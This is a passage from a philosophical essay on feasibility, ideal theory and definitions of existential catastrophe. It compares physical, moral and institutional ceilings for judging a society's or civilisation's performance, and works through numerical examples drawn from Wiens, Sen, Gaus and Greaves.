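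Forethought's percentile is based on likelihood, so its ceiling can be lower because people are unwilling to bring about a better future, not only because they are unable to. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that people will choose a wonderful future, that future barely affects the ceiling, even if they could easily bring it about. The ceiling is therefore too low for measuring how well people could have done.

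Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible for a group if the group would be reasonably likely to achieve it by trying. On this account, Australia could feasibly settle refugees on its own territory instead of sending them offshore, even if its government is determined not to, but it could not feasibly eradicate recreational drugs, because it would probably fail however hard it tried.

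Holly Lawford-Smith developed this idea into two notions, which Wiens describes. In her yes-or-no sense, an outcome is feasible if someone would have any chance of achieving it by trying something that logic and the laws of nature allow, which rules out very little. In her graded sense, one outcome is more feasible than another if people would be more likely to achieve it by trying. Money, technology, institutions and culture matter here as "soft constraints", which make success less likely without ruling it out. If a land reform would have a 60% chance of success if a government attempted it, and a world state would have a 1% chance, both are feasible in the yes-or-no sense, but the land reform is more feasible in the graded sense. To get a ceiling from the graded sense, we would have to choose a minimum chance of success, which the account doesn't provide.

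Wiens objects that this account separates constraints that belong together. Institutions and cultures can change, but there are still hard limits on how much they can change and on what people can do with them. The yes-or-no sense of "feasible" also conflicts with how people use the word. When Nigeria's president Goodluck Jonathan said an African free trade regime was not feasible by 2017, he didn't mean it would break a law of nature.

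Wiens also objects that the account assumes people try, and so ignores whatever stops them from trying. Fear, rather than a moral failing, may leave people unable to take a risk when the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate. Wiens suggests that this happened when international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. Southwood describes a similar problem for his own earlier proposal. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps had such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he could not try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, so the account implies that the rescue is feasible for him, which many people find hard to believe.

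A defender of the account therefore needs to separate Phelps's phobia from Bill's selfishness. The philosopher Zofia Stemplowska proposes that an action is feasible if some incentive would make the person likely to do it. This suits political questions, since governments can change incentives. But she has to make an exception for people who refuse on moral grounds, because someone who wouldn't murder for any bribe is still able to kill. Estlund replies that this exception isn't enough. He has no moral objection to dancing like a chicken in public, and no reward would get him to do it, but he still could.

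### Wiens's feasibility frontier

Economists use a production possibility frontier to show which combinations of goods an economy can make from its labour, capital and materials. If steel is scarce, building more ships means building fewer bridges. Wiens extends the idea to everything people need to change a society, including technology, institutions and motivation. People's fears and prejudices, and the norms and incentives around them, limit what they can motivate themselves to do.

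People can convert some of these resources into others, for example by using institutions and technology to encourage better attitudes. They can also use political will now for reforms that will make cooperation easier later. But they can't convert everything, and whatever they use for one aim is no longer available for another.

Wiens proposes that an outcome is feasible only if people could bring it about with the stock of resources they have now, or with one they could reach from it through conversion and investment. He offers this as a necessary condition, not a complete definition.

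People must also be able to meet all of an outcome's requirements at once. Wiens imagines a reform that takes 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 units of motivation, 5 units of technology and $15 million. A society might be able to supply any one of these but not all four, because supplying one could use up what it needs for another. A ceiling that combines the best achievable level of freedom with the best achievable level of equality may therefore be out of reach. The 2010 health study's life table has a similar weakness because it combines death rates from different countries.

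The frontier has problems of its own. Southwood points out that winning ten lotteries in one day is consistent with a person's present resources. If that were enough to make an outcome feasible, the ceiling could be a future that depends on an absurd run of luck. He also argues that all the main accounts of feasibility concern what someone can bring about, but some institutions may arise without anyone bringing them about. Democracy in Equatorial Guinea, for instance, might be possible only through gradual changes that no person or government could carry out.

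### Ideals as targets

Wiens uses the frontier to argue against treating a political ideal as a long-term goal. If the ideal lies beyond the frontier, the history that would lead to it starts from conditions unlike ours, so we have no reason to expect the best path open to us to end in the same place. If the ideal is within the frontier, it is the best feasible world, but we would have to establish that before aiming at it. Wiens thinks nobody can establish this beyond the medium term, because too many causes interact over such long periods.

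The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting all the others may no longer be best. The best achievable society may therefore not be the one that most resembles the ideal. In Estlund's example of compensation for victims, copying one institution from the ideal society could make an ordinary society worse. Wiens recommends that philosophers study actual social failures instead of trying to get close to an ideal.

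Enoch's argument doesn't show that an ideal can't be the top of a scale. He explicitly sets aside the view that ideals only help us rank the alternatives. He draws a comparison with utilitarians, who judge an act by how much wellbeing it produces but don't advise people to calculate wellbeing before every act, because people who did so would often produce less of it. In the same way, an ideal can be a good standard for measuring outcomes even if people shouldn't use it to decide what to do.

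Wiens's doubts are a bigger problem for a realistic ceiling than for a moral one. If nobody can locate the frontier beyond the medium term, nobody can say what fraction of the best institutionally achievable future a civilisation will reach in a million years. An institutional ceiling may work for a tax reform over the next decade, but for the far future it is close to guesswork. It is also hard to say what a society of morally flawless people would achieve, but that estimate doesn't require predicting how real people will behave.

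### Deciding and criticising

Southwood thinks many people are torn over whether we can be required to do something infeasible. Saying that we ought to do it seems like wishful thinking, but denying it can let people off too easily, especially if they are partly responsible for making it infeasible. He suggests that we use "ought" both to decide what to do, which requires feasible options, and to criticise others, whom we can hold to a standard they could not have met. If he is right, a ceiling that is too high for making decisions can still be suitable for criticism.

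He also warns that our judgements of feasibility are unreliable. People call things infeasible that are merely unlikely, or that they think are wrong. They may also confuse one proposal with another, deciding, for example, that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible when only a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices is. These mistakes lower the ceiling and make the society being measured look better than it is.

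### One society, three ceilings

Suppose a country has a million people in severe poverty and relieves 300,000 of them. To keep the moral view simple, let the country's value be the number of people it relieves. If it devoted all its labour, land and machinery to the task, it could relieve all one million.

If everyone behaved as they should, it would relieve 800,000. This is less than the physical maximum because people are entitled to keep some of their time and money. Estlund calls a theory "harsh" if it demands more sacrifice than morality does, and regards all such theories as false. But many citizens evade taxes, so the best system that could last would relieve only 400,000.

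| Ceiling | People relieved at the ceiling | Country's score | Shortfall | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1,000,000 | 30% | 70% | Aspiration |
| Moral | 800,000 | 37.5% | 62.5% | Blame |
| Institutional | 400,000 | 75% | 25% | Planning |

People who disagree about feasibility will disagree about which row shows the real shortfall. If the citizens have to try, the conditional account makes 800,000 feasible, because they would succeed if they all tried. If the government has to try, tax evasion is a circumstance it faces, and the feasible number falls to 400,000. On Wiens's account, 800,000 is infeasible for the citizens too if they can't bring themselves to pay.

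The institutional ceiling is the right one for planning. A finance minister can use it to see that reform could help another 100,000 people, and that a budget that relies on helping 500,000 more will fail. But it is a poor basis for blame. If evasion spreads until the best lasting system can relieve only 300,000 people, the country's score rises from 75% to 100%, although nobody is better off and the citizens are behaving worse.

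The shortfall from the moral ceiling stays at 62.5% when evasion spreads, so worse behaviour can't improve the score. The country ought to lift 500,000 more people out of poverty than it does. Better institutions could reach 100,000 of them at the original level of evasion. The other 400,000 remain poor because citizens don't behave as they should.

This doesn't show how much blame each citizen deserves. Estlund imagines two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die unless one operates and the other stitches the wound. Each will go golfing whatever the other does. An operation without stitches would make the death agonising, so neither should act alone. The patient seems to have been wronged, but it is hard to say which doctor acted wrongly. Estlund answers that some moral requirements apply to people together without applying to any one of them. If a citizen's taxes would achieve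 nothing unless others paid too, the 62.5% may likewise be a collective failing.

The physical ceiling adds another 200,000 people whose poverty is nobody's fault and whom a minister can't plan on helping. But the number shows how much improvement is possible beyond what good behaviour could achieve. A new technology that let people produce more in the same hours, for example, could help some of them without anyone making a greater sacrifice.

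The institutional ceiling can also be higher than the moral one. Suppose a dictatorship could last in this country and relieve 900,000 people by forcing others to work. Wiens keeps moral judgements out of feasibility, so he would count this outcome as feasible. The institutional ceiling would then be 900,000, and the country's institutional shortfall would rise from 25% to 67%. The dictatorship would score 112.5% against the moral ceiling, because the scale measures only how many people are relieved, not how many are forced to work.

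## Sen's objection that comparing outcomes needs no ideal

That country scores differently against the physical, moral and institutional ceilings, but its options rank in the same order against all three. A reform that relieves 350,000 people is better than one that relieves 320,000 whichever ceiling is used, so a minister choosing between them could ignore the ceilings. Amartya Sen makes a similar objection to theories of justice like Rawls's in the article "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?" (2006), and develops it in his book *The Idea of Justice* (2009).

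Sen calls a theory of justice "transcendental" if it describes a perfectly just society, and "comparative" if it ranks the societies that people could actually have. He argues that comparisons don't depend on a description of perfection. Campaigners against slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries didn't think abolition would make the world perfectly just, and didn't have to agree on what a perfectly just world would be like. In a lecture with the same title as the book, Sen (2008) compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with the same country if it insured everyone and changed nothing else. Neither country is perfectly just, so a theory that only separates just societies from unjust ones can't be used to rank one above the other, although the second is clearly better.

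### Everest and the Mona Lisa

Sen argues that we don't need to know the best option to compare two others. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help us compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley, and we can measure those two without knowing that Everest exists.

He also argues that knowing the best option is not enough to rank the others. Someone can be sure that the Mona Lisa is the best picture in the world without knowing whether a Picasso is better than a Dalí. If we know only which of ten options is best, the other nine can still be ranked in 362,880 ways, not counting ties.

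Sen argues against ranking other outcomes by how closely they resemble the best one, because similarity in description is a poor guide to closeness in value. A person who prefers red wine to white may prefer either one to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

Distance from an ideal also has several dimensions. In Rawls's theory, a society can fall short by violating various liberties, by denying people fair opportunities or by distributing income and wealth unfairly. Suppose one country censors its newspapers and another closes its universities to the poor. A perfectly just country would do neither, but we can't tell from that which of the two is closer to it. We would have to decide how much censorship matters compared with exclusion from education, and then we could compare the two countries directly.

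Forethought's scale avoids this problem because it measures distance in value, after someone has used a moral view to weigh the different considerations. But that weighing is the difficult part. Two people who agree on the best feasible future could still weigh the considerations differently and give common-sense utopia very different scores.

People may also agree on many comparisons without agreeing on what is best. In Sen's example, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is too poor to have any other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks that each child has a serious claim and that impartial people could disagree about who should get the flute. They could still all agree that giving it to any of the children is better than smashing it. The comparisons that everyone accepts form what *The Idea of Justice* calls a partial ranking, which Sen thinks is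 often enough to identify urgent injustices such as famine or torture.

### When meeting more of the conditions makes things worse

Lipsey and Lancaster's theory of second best gives another reason not to rank societies by their resemblance to an ideal. Suppose a product costs $20 a unit to make, and each unit causes $40 of pollution damage. At a price of *P* dollars, buyers take 120 − *P* units a year. The best outcome requires both competition, which brings the price down to the producers' costs, and a $40 tax, which makes producers pay for the pollution. The last column shows what the product is worth to buyers, minus the costs of production and pollution.

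| Arrangement | Price | Units sold | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with a pollution tax | $60 | 60 | $1,800 |
| Monopoly without a tax | $70 | 50 | $1,750 |
| Monopoly with a tax | $90 | 30 | $1,350 |
| Competition without a tax | $20 | 100 | $1,000 |

The untaxed monopoly meets neither condition, but it achieves 97% of the best possible benefit. The monopolist charges a high price out of self-interest, which limits pollution almost as well as the tax would. If parliament will never pass the tax, breaking up the monopoly reduces the benefit to 56% of the best possible, even though the market then meets one of the two conditions.

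The same figures illustrate the main argument of Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Gaus pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, where height represents justice and similar societies lie close together. Because institutions interact, the landscape has many peaks rather than one, so a step uphill doesn't always lead towards the highest peak, and the way there may lead downhill. A government that starts with the untaxed monopoly and can pass only one reform at a time has to accept a loss before it can reach the best arrangement. If it introduces the tax first, it loses $400 a year until it breaks up the monopoly. After that it gains only $50 a year over where it started, so it needs eight years to recover the loss from each year of waiting.

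The second reform might also fail. If failure would leave the country permanently with a taxed monopoly, the plan is worthwhile only if the second reform is more than 89% likely to succeed, even ignoring the losses along the way. Gaus calls this kind of decision, between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain ideal, "The Choice". He thinks we know little about societies very different from our own, so we can rarely be confident enough to accept the losses.

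In the *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018), the social scientist Scott Page gives a larger example. A society has to choose a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic procedure for each of ten tasks, which allows 59,049 combinations. Page gives the ideal combination a justice score of 100. A society that differs from it on two tasks scores 80, while one that differs on eight scores 90. The second society is much less like the ideal but more just.

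Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, summarises Gaus's advice as climbing the mountain you are on, because you probably can't see or reach the highest one. Holbo himself objects that Rawls's realistic utopia is too ideal to be a practical plan but makes too many concessions to human weakness to teach us about perfection. A commenter replied that a realistic ideal can still motivate people to keep climbing.

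In the same symposium, David Wiens challenges the landscape metaphor and suggests that it has caused wider confusion about how ideals relate to practical questions of justice. One weakness of the metaphor is that a landscape already has a height at every point. Anyone who could draw it would know how just each society was before looking for the highest peak, so the peak would play no part in comparing the others. The metaphor also assumes a way to measure how similar two societies are. Page counts the tasks on which they differ, which treats a change in how a country chooses its judges as no bigger than a change in how it assigns parking spaces.

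### Benchmark, target and gauge

Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, points out that Sen neither judges societies against an ideal nor recommends pursuing one. Rawls does both, and he also seems to use the ideal to gauge how people may respond to injustice.

Some comparisons do depend on an ideal, and this is the case for a benchmark. Nobody could rank copies of the Mona Lisa by accuracy without knowing what the original looks like. In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) gives the example of purity, where one sample is purer than another only because it is closer to being completely pure. He thinks justice might be similar.

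Defenders of a benchmark can also answer the problem of second best if they measure distance from the ideal by what makes it valuable, such as freedom from oppression, rather than by its institutions. Critics reply that this makes the ideal redundant. If we can tell which of two societies is less oppressive, we can rank them without mentioning a society with no oppression. The ideal would be harder to do without if justice required a middle amount of something, as health requires a body temperature of about 37 °C, but it is hard to think of a plausible principle of justice like that.

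Thinking about the ideal can still improve our comparisons, because a ranking that doesn't put the ideal society first must be wrong. Thinking about a dystopia can also help, since a good ranking should put it near the bottom. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects Sen's claim that the ideal is redundant but agrees that theorists should give priority to changes that would make societies more just.

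The monopoly example supports using the ideal as a target, because a government that considers only the next reform will never reach the best arrangement. But real governments don't have a table of results. Wiens's doubts about long-range prediction apply to them, and their idea of the best society will probably change before they reach it, so sacrifices made for their current ideal may not bring them closer to the later one. They may do better to choose reforms that they can learn from and reverse. A country whose regions try different institutions can't be perfectly just, because some regions will try unjust ones, but it may become more just over time than a country that commits to one plan.

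In his discussion of civil disobedience, Rawls holds that only nonviolent resistance is permissible in a nearly just society, but that militant resistance may be justified in a deeply unjust one. This suggests that we need to know how far a society is from the ideal before we can say what its citizens may do.

We can test this by changing the ideal while keeping the society the same. Suppose a man believes that in an ideal society, people's prospects would depend only on their talents and choices. He then decides that talents are a matter of luck too, and that prospects should depend on choices alone. His society is now further from his ideal, but that hardly permits him to use violence. Discovering that some of his neighbours were keeping slaves could have changed what he was permitted to do. The severity of an injustice seems to depend on what people are suffering, not on how good the ideal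 is. Similarly, a fall in a future's score doesn't by itself justify harsher measures to improve it.

### Which claims need a fraction

Estlund accepts, for the sake of argument, that comparisons are all we need to make choices. But when results are uncertain, we need to know how much better one option is than another as well as how they rank, for justice as for futures. In his example, a 50% chance of one reform is as good as a guarantee of another if the first would improve justice twice as much.

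Forethought derives the sizes of such improvements from gambles. Estlund denies that one gamble can be more just than another, so he takes the differences in justice as given. On either approach, someone choosing between two prospects needs value differences but not a zero or a best outcome.

Other claims depend on what the best option is. Mount McKinley is about 300 metres higher than Kilimanjaro, and would be even if Everest were twice as high. But Kilimanjaro would then no longer be two thirds as high as the world's highest mountain. The table gives the equivalent claims about futures.

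| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This future is better than that one | A ranking |
| This gamble is better than that guaranteed future | Value differences |
| This project would do twice as much good as that one | Value differences |
| This future is twice as good as that one | Value differences and a zero |
| This reform would close half the gap between our prospects and the best | Value differences and a best outcome |
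| This future is 10% as good as the best | Value differences, a zero and a best outcome |

Estlund makes a similar point about justice. Even if we know how much more just one society is than another, we can't call either "nearly just" or "far from just" without a fixed point. Without one, we can't even say that slavery is unjust, only that it is less just than something else. Estlund thinks these judgments are too much to give up. But the fixed point doesn't have to be the best possible society. Rawls, for instance, allows that a society can be entirely just even though a better arrangement is possible.

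Measuring how much room for improvement remains requires knowing what the best outcome is worth. Suppose our prospects are worth 50, one reform would raise them to 60, and another would raise them to 55. The first reform is better by 5 whatever the best outcome is worth. But it closes half the gap between our current prospects and the best outcome if the best is worth 70, and only 2% of it if the best is worth 550.

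The value of the best outcome can affect what people should do. Suppose a research programme uses up 2 units of value and has a 10% chance of finding a way to reach the best outcome. If it fails, the society adopts the first reform anyway. If the best outcome is worth 70, the research has an expected benefit of 1 and isn't worth doing. If the best outcome is worth 550, the expected benefit is 49. Sen could rightly reply that this is still a choice between two options, doing the research and not doing it, and the decision doesn't require a fraction or a zero. But the best outcome is one of the possible results, so its value has to be part of the calculation.

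Forethought's factor of 36 needs a best outcome for the same reason, but someone deciding which project to fund usually can't make every future perfect. The factor assumes an 80% chance of survival and that surviving futures achieve 10% of the best future's value. On those numbers, a project that raised the chance of survival by one percentage point would gain 0.1% of the best future's value. A project that raised the value of surviving futures from 10% to 10.1% would gain 0.08%, so the survival project is better despite the factor of 36.

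## Best achievable when, by whom and on what evidence

Both of those gains are fractions of what the best feasible future is worth today. In a century, that future may be out of reach, or people may still be able to reach it but not intend to try. Many writers on existential risk define an existential catastrophe as a loss of humanity's "potential". To measure such a loss, they must therefore specify a date, whose actions could realise the potential, and what evidence to use in judging how likely each future is.

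### Definitions by potential and by expected value

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or if it threatens the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". His benchmark is technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Humanity might die out before this stage or stagnate permanently below it. It might also reach maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair, or with good prospects that it then ruins. Bostrom's definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad overall, so extinction counts as one even on moral theories that make it fairly benign.

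Ord gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He deliberately doesn't specify how the possible futures determine this potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes passages in which he also leaves the threshold vague, but requires that very little potential remain and that any chance of recovery be remote. An existential catastrophe need not be a visible disaster. If humanity could do far better than it does now, an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress would be one. Ord compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer at first, though the long-term result may be terrible.

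Critics think these definitions rest on a contested view of what the future is for. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that a civilisation living happily on Earth until the sun dies would count as an existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* links concern about unrealised potential to total utilitarianism and to transhumanist hopes for more fulfilling posthuman lives. The objection is stronger against Bostrom than against Ord, because by Bostrom's definition a civilisation that never reaches technological maturity has stagnated, however content it is. On Ord's definition, it has lost most of its potential only if a larger or more advanced civilisation would have been much better.

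Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed an alternative. They imagine a totalitarian regime taking over the world, with a slight chance that humanity ever escapes. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. If it isn't, the term leaves out the kind of event that people want to prevent. If it is, and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential isn't all or nothing, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They also define the opposite, an event after which expected value is much higher than before, such as, probably, the origin of life on Earth. They call this an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

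### Three readings of potential

Greaves considers three things that "potential" could mean: the value of the best future that is still possible, the expected value of the future, or the expected value of the future assuming humanity follows its best course of action.

An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and humanity's prospects have an expected value of 10. If everyone acted for the best, the expected value would be 80, with the rest lost to bad luck. In the first of two possible events, which Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a dictatorship takes over the world and people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing it. Suppose the future under the dictators is worth no more than extinction, and overthrowing them would restore the earlier prospects. In the second event, the world permanently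 commits itself to a pleasant but modest future worth 12.

| Reading of "potential" | Before | After the takeover | After the commitment to a modest future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Expected value | 10 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Expected value if humanity follows its best course | 80 | 80 | 12 |

On the first reading, the takeover destroys no potential, because a future worth 100 is still possible. Greaves also doubts that any future becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom, so potential in this sense might never fall. A defender could count only futures with a realistic chance, but that brings in probabilities, and Greaves argues that it is then more natural to use expected value. Potential wouldn't fall under a cut-off like Forethought's percentile either. If a future worth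 100 had a 5% chance before the takeover, it has a 0.05% chance afterwards, which is still more than one in ten thousand.

If we assume that humanity follows its best course, the takeover also doesn't count as a loss, because that course includes the dictators giving up power. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because we don't expect people to do what is best afterwards. The remaining measure, expected value, falls by 99%. She concludes that definitions based on potential are equivalent to definitions based on expected value when "potential" is properly understood, and that dropping the word would be less confusing.

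The commitment to a modest future makes the readings diverge in the other direction, lowering the value of the best possible future by 88% but raising expected value from 10 to 12. Cotton-Barratt and Ord notice a related consequence of Bostrom's definition, which compares humanity with its most optimistic potential. Under that definition, failing to bring about a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe.

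Readers argued about this kind of case in the comments on MichaelDickens (2020), *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*. WilliamKiely felt it was wrong to say that an existential catastrophe had happened in a future that was about to be astronomically good. MichaelStJules replied that such a future might be closer in value to extinction than to the best people could realistically have achieved, and that the term "existential catastrophe" is supposed to convey those stakes.

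In the example, the guarantee of 12 is good news, and anyone who thinks it a disaster on balance must believe the prospects were better than 10. But the guarantee also rules out an extra 88 units that people might have achieved. Measuring against a ceiling counts that lost opportunity in full, while an expected value includes it only in proportion to its probability. So expected value is the better guide to which events to prevent, but it can't replace the best achievable future as the top of a scale.

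### The date of the baseline

Suppose the best attainable future is worth 100. Governments then sign a badly drafted space treaty that nobody can ever amend, which reduces the best attainable future to 40, and people go on to achieve 30. That is 30% of the best future attainable before the treaty, but 75% of the best attainable after it.

Both figures are correct. The total shortfall is 70, of which the treaty caused 60 and later generations caused 10. Proportionally, the treaty preserved 40% of the original value and later generations achieved 75% of that, or 30% of the original. Someone judging the civilisation's whole history needs the earlier date. Later generations could fairly object to it as a measure of their own conduct, because they could never have achieved more than 40.

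Updating the date from which the best achievable future is judged can make a mistake look like progress. If people were heading for a future worth 50 out of a possible 100 before the treaty, they were on course for 50% of the best. After the treaty they are heading for 30 out of a possible 40, which is 75%, even though their future has become worse by 20. In the extreme case, the date is the end of history, when nothing can change any more. The best achievable future is then the one that happened, so every civilisation with a history worth more than zero scores 100%.

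Changing the date can also change the zero point. Suppose people had already enjoyed 10 of their eventual 30 units of value when they signed the treaty. Extinction that day would have left those 10 units in place. If that outcome is the zero point, later generations achieved (30 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 67%, of what was still at stake.

The date also affects what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the dictators in the escape hatch case find the weakness in their regime and remove it. Expected value falls from 0.1 to 0. Humanity loses all the expected value it had just before, which is a further 1% of what it had before the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe. That seems right for people living under the regime, because the chance of escape was all the expected value they had left.

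In another of their examples, an inescapable regime lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord place the catastrophe at the beginning of the regime, because most of the damage was done by then. Ord dates slow disasters in a similar way. His estimate of the risk from climate change over the next hundred years is the risk of passing a point of no return in that time, even if the worst effects come much later.

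MichaelDickens describes "disappointing futures", in which civilisation never collapses or falls into dystopia but never realises its potential either. For example, humanity might stay on Earth for a few billion years until the expanding sun destroys it. He points out that such a failure doesn't happen at any particular time. Suppose every century of inaction lowers the expected value of the future by 1%. After a hundred centuries, 63% of it has gone, although no single century came close to losing half. An analyst who resets the baseline each century will never find a catastrophe, so measuring the full loss requires keeping the original baseline.

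Greaves describes the opposite problem, which arises with a very short disaster. In her example, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them all their lives. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. This could lower expected value as much as extinction would if measured from today, but the future from 2200 onwards would have lost nothing. Greaves's preferred definition therefore requires a permanent loss. She admits that the example is unrealistic and that the requirement serves mainly to focus attention on the cases people worry about.

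### Judging by results or by evidence

The best achievable future also depends on whether we judge people ex post, by how things turn out, or ex ante, by the probabilities beforehand. Suppose a government has ten plans for settling space. One leads to a future worth 100 and the other nine lead to extinction, but nobody can tell which is which. The government can also reject all ten and get a future worth 50.

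Judged ex post, the best achievable future is worth 100, so a government that rejects the plans scores 50%. Judged ex ante, a random plan is worth 10 and rejecting the plans is worth 50, so the same government scores 100%. A government that gambled and happened to choose the right plan would score 100% ex post, although gambling had only a fifth of the expected value of rejecting the plans. Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between objective obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, including ones the agent doesn't know, and subjective obligations, which depend on the agent's beliefs or evidence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019).

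Greaves considers an ex post definition of existential catastrophe, on which an event counts only if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. On this definition, people living just after the dictators' takeover couldn't be sure that it was a catastrophe. There would be a 99% chance that it was, but if someone later overthrew the dictators, it would turn out not to have been one.

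An ex post definition may also include too much. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The small delay changes which people are born, and a century later one of them sets up a permanent dictatorship. By this definition, your help was an existential catastrophe, which Greaves finds arguably a little strange. One response is to count only the harm within the event itself, as we do when we count the deaths in a tsunami. But most of the harm of a permanent dictatorship comes long after the takeover, so this would exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe. Another response is to count only effects that people could reasonably have predicted, but that is already close to an ex ante definition.

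Bostrom also uses ex ante probabilities, by which he means roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. An empty cave is unsafe in this sense if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

### When the evidence is the bad news

Greaves's preferred definition uses evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly a particular person's evidence at a particular time supports each claim. Defining a catastrophe as any event after which these probabilities are much worse would exclude extinction, because extinction would leave nobody with any evidence.

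Her case "Secret lock-in" creates another difficulty. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms. People reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, but powerful AI technology has made it permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows. If people discover the truth years later, their evidence suddenly points to a much worse future. Yet the discovery seems to reveal a catastrophe that happened when the dictators took over, rather than being one itself.

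Greaves therefore asks how expected value would change if we adjusted the probabilities to make an event certain. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

**EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))**

EV is the expected value of the future on the present evidence. EV(C) and EV(X) are the expected values after the same adjustment for C and for X, where X is immediate but painless extinction. The fraction α is her threshold of 50% or 90%. Even at 90%, the escape hatch takeover qualifies, because it lowers expected value by 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, which is more than 9, or 90% of the loss from extinction.

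The result depends on the kind of adjustment. Conditioning treats C as something we have learned, so we discard every possible world in which C doesn't happen and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In counterfactual imaging, we treat C as a change to the world and move the probability of each world without C to the worlds that might have resulted if C had happened there, keeping the past as similar as possible.

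Suppose people under the secretly permanent regime think there is a 20% chance that it is permanent. The future is worth 0 if the regime is permanent and 10 if it isn't. C is the publication of documents that seem to prove the regime is permanent but could be forgeries.

| Possible world | Value | Probability now | After conditioning on C | After imaging on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent regime, documents published | 0 | 9% | 90% | 20% |
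| Permanent regime, no documents | 0 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Temporary regime, documents published | 10 | 1% | 10% | 80% |
| Temporary regime, no documents | 10 | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| **Expected value** | | **8** | **1** | **8** |

Conditioning cuts the expected value from 8 to 1, a loss of 87.5%, so publication is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%. Imaging leaves the expected value at 8, because publishing documents about a regime doesn't make it permanent. To find out what publication would do to the future, we have to hold fixed how likely the regime was to be permanent, though it may look odd that imaging puts 80% of the probability on worlds with misleading documents.

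The same difference arises in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there, so conditioning favours taking one box and imaging favours taking both.

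News can still be a catastrophe under imaging if it causes enough harm. Suppose the documents would make the resistance give up, so that the future under a temporary regime would be worth 2 instead of 10. The expected value after imaging would then be 1.6, a loss of 80%.

Greaves doesn't think conditioning would lead people to waste resources on preventing discoveries. People probably couldn't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. But under the conditioning definition, a regime that burned the documents would still lower the risk of existential catastrophe without making anyone better off, which is a good reason to prefer imaging.

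Objective chances, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind, offer another solution. If the dictators make their regime permanent, the chance of a good future falls at that moment whether or not anybody knows, and a later discovery doesn't change it. We can then define a catastrophe simply as a large fall in expected value over time. Chances from fundamental physics won't work here, just as they wouldn't for Forethought's percentile, because in a deterministic universe no event would ever lower expected value. Greaves suggests using chances from a higher level of description. At this level, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if its atoms determine the result. President Kennedy was also describing events at a higher level than particles when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

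Choosing a level is difficult because biology, psychology and political science might assign different chances to the same event. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities for this reason, but these work poorly for past events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. On the evidence available in 2023, its arrival is already certain, so making it certain changes nothing. One reply is to use the evidence from just before the dictatorship began. A past catastrophe therefore needs a dated baseline, as the space treaty does.

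### Professor Procrastinate

What people can achieve may also depend on what they will choose to do later. The philosopher Holly Smith devised the standard example, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter later used their own version. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If he accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If he accepts and doesn't write it, the student will get no job. The professor is able to write the review, but if he accepted, he would freely choose not to.

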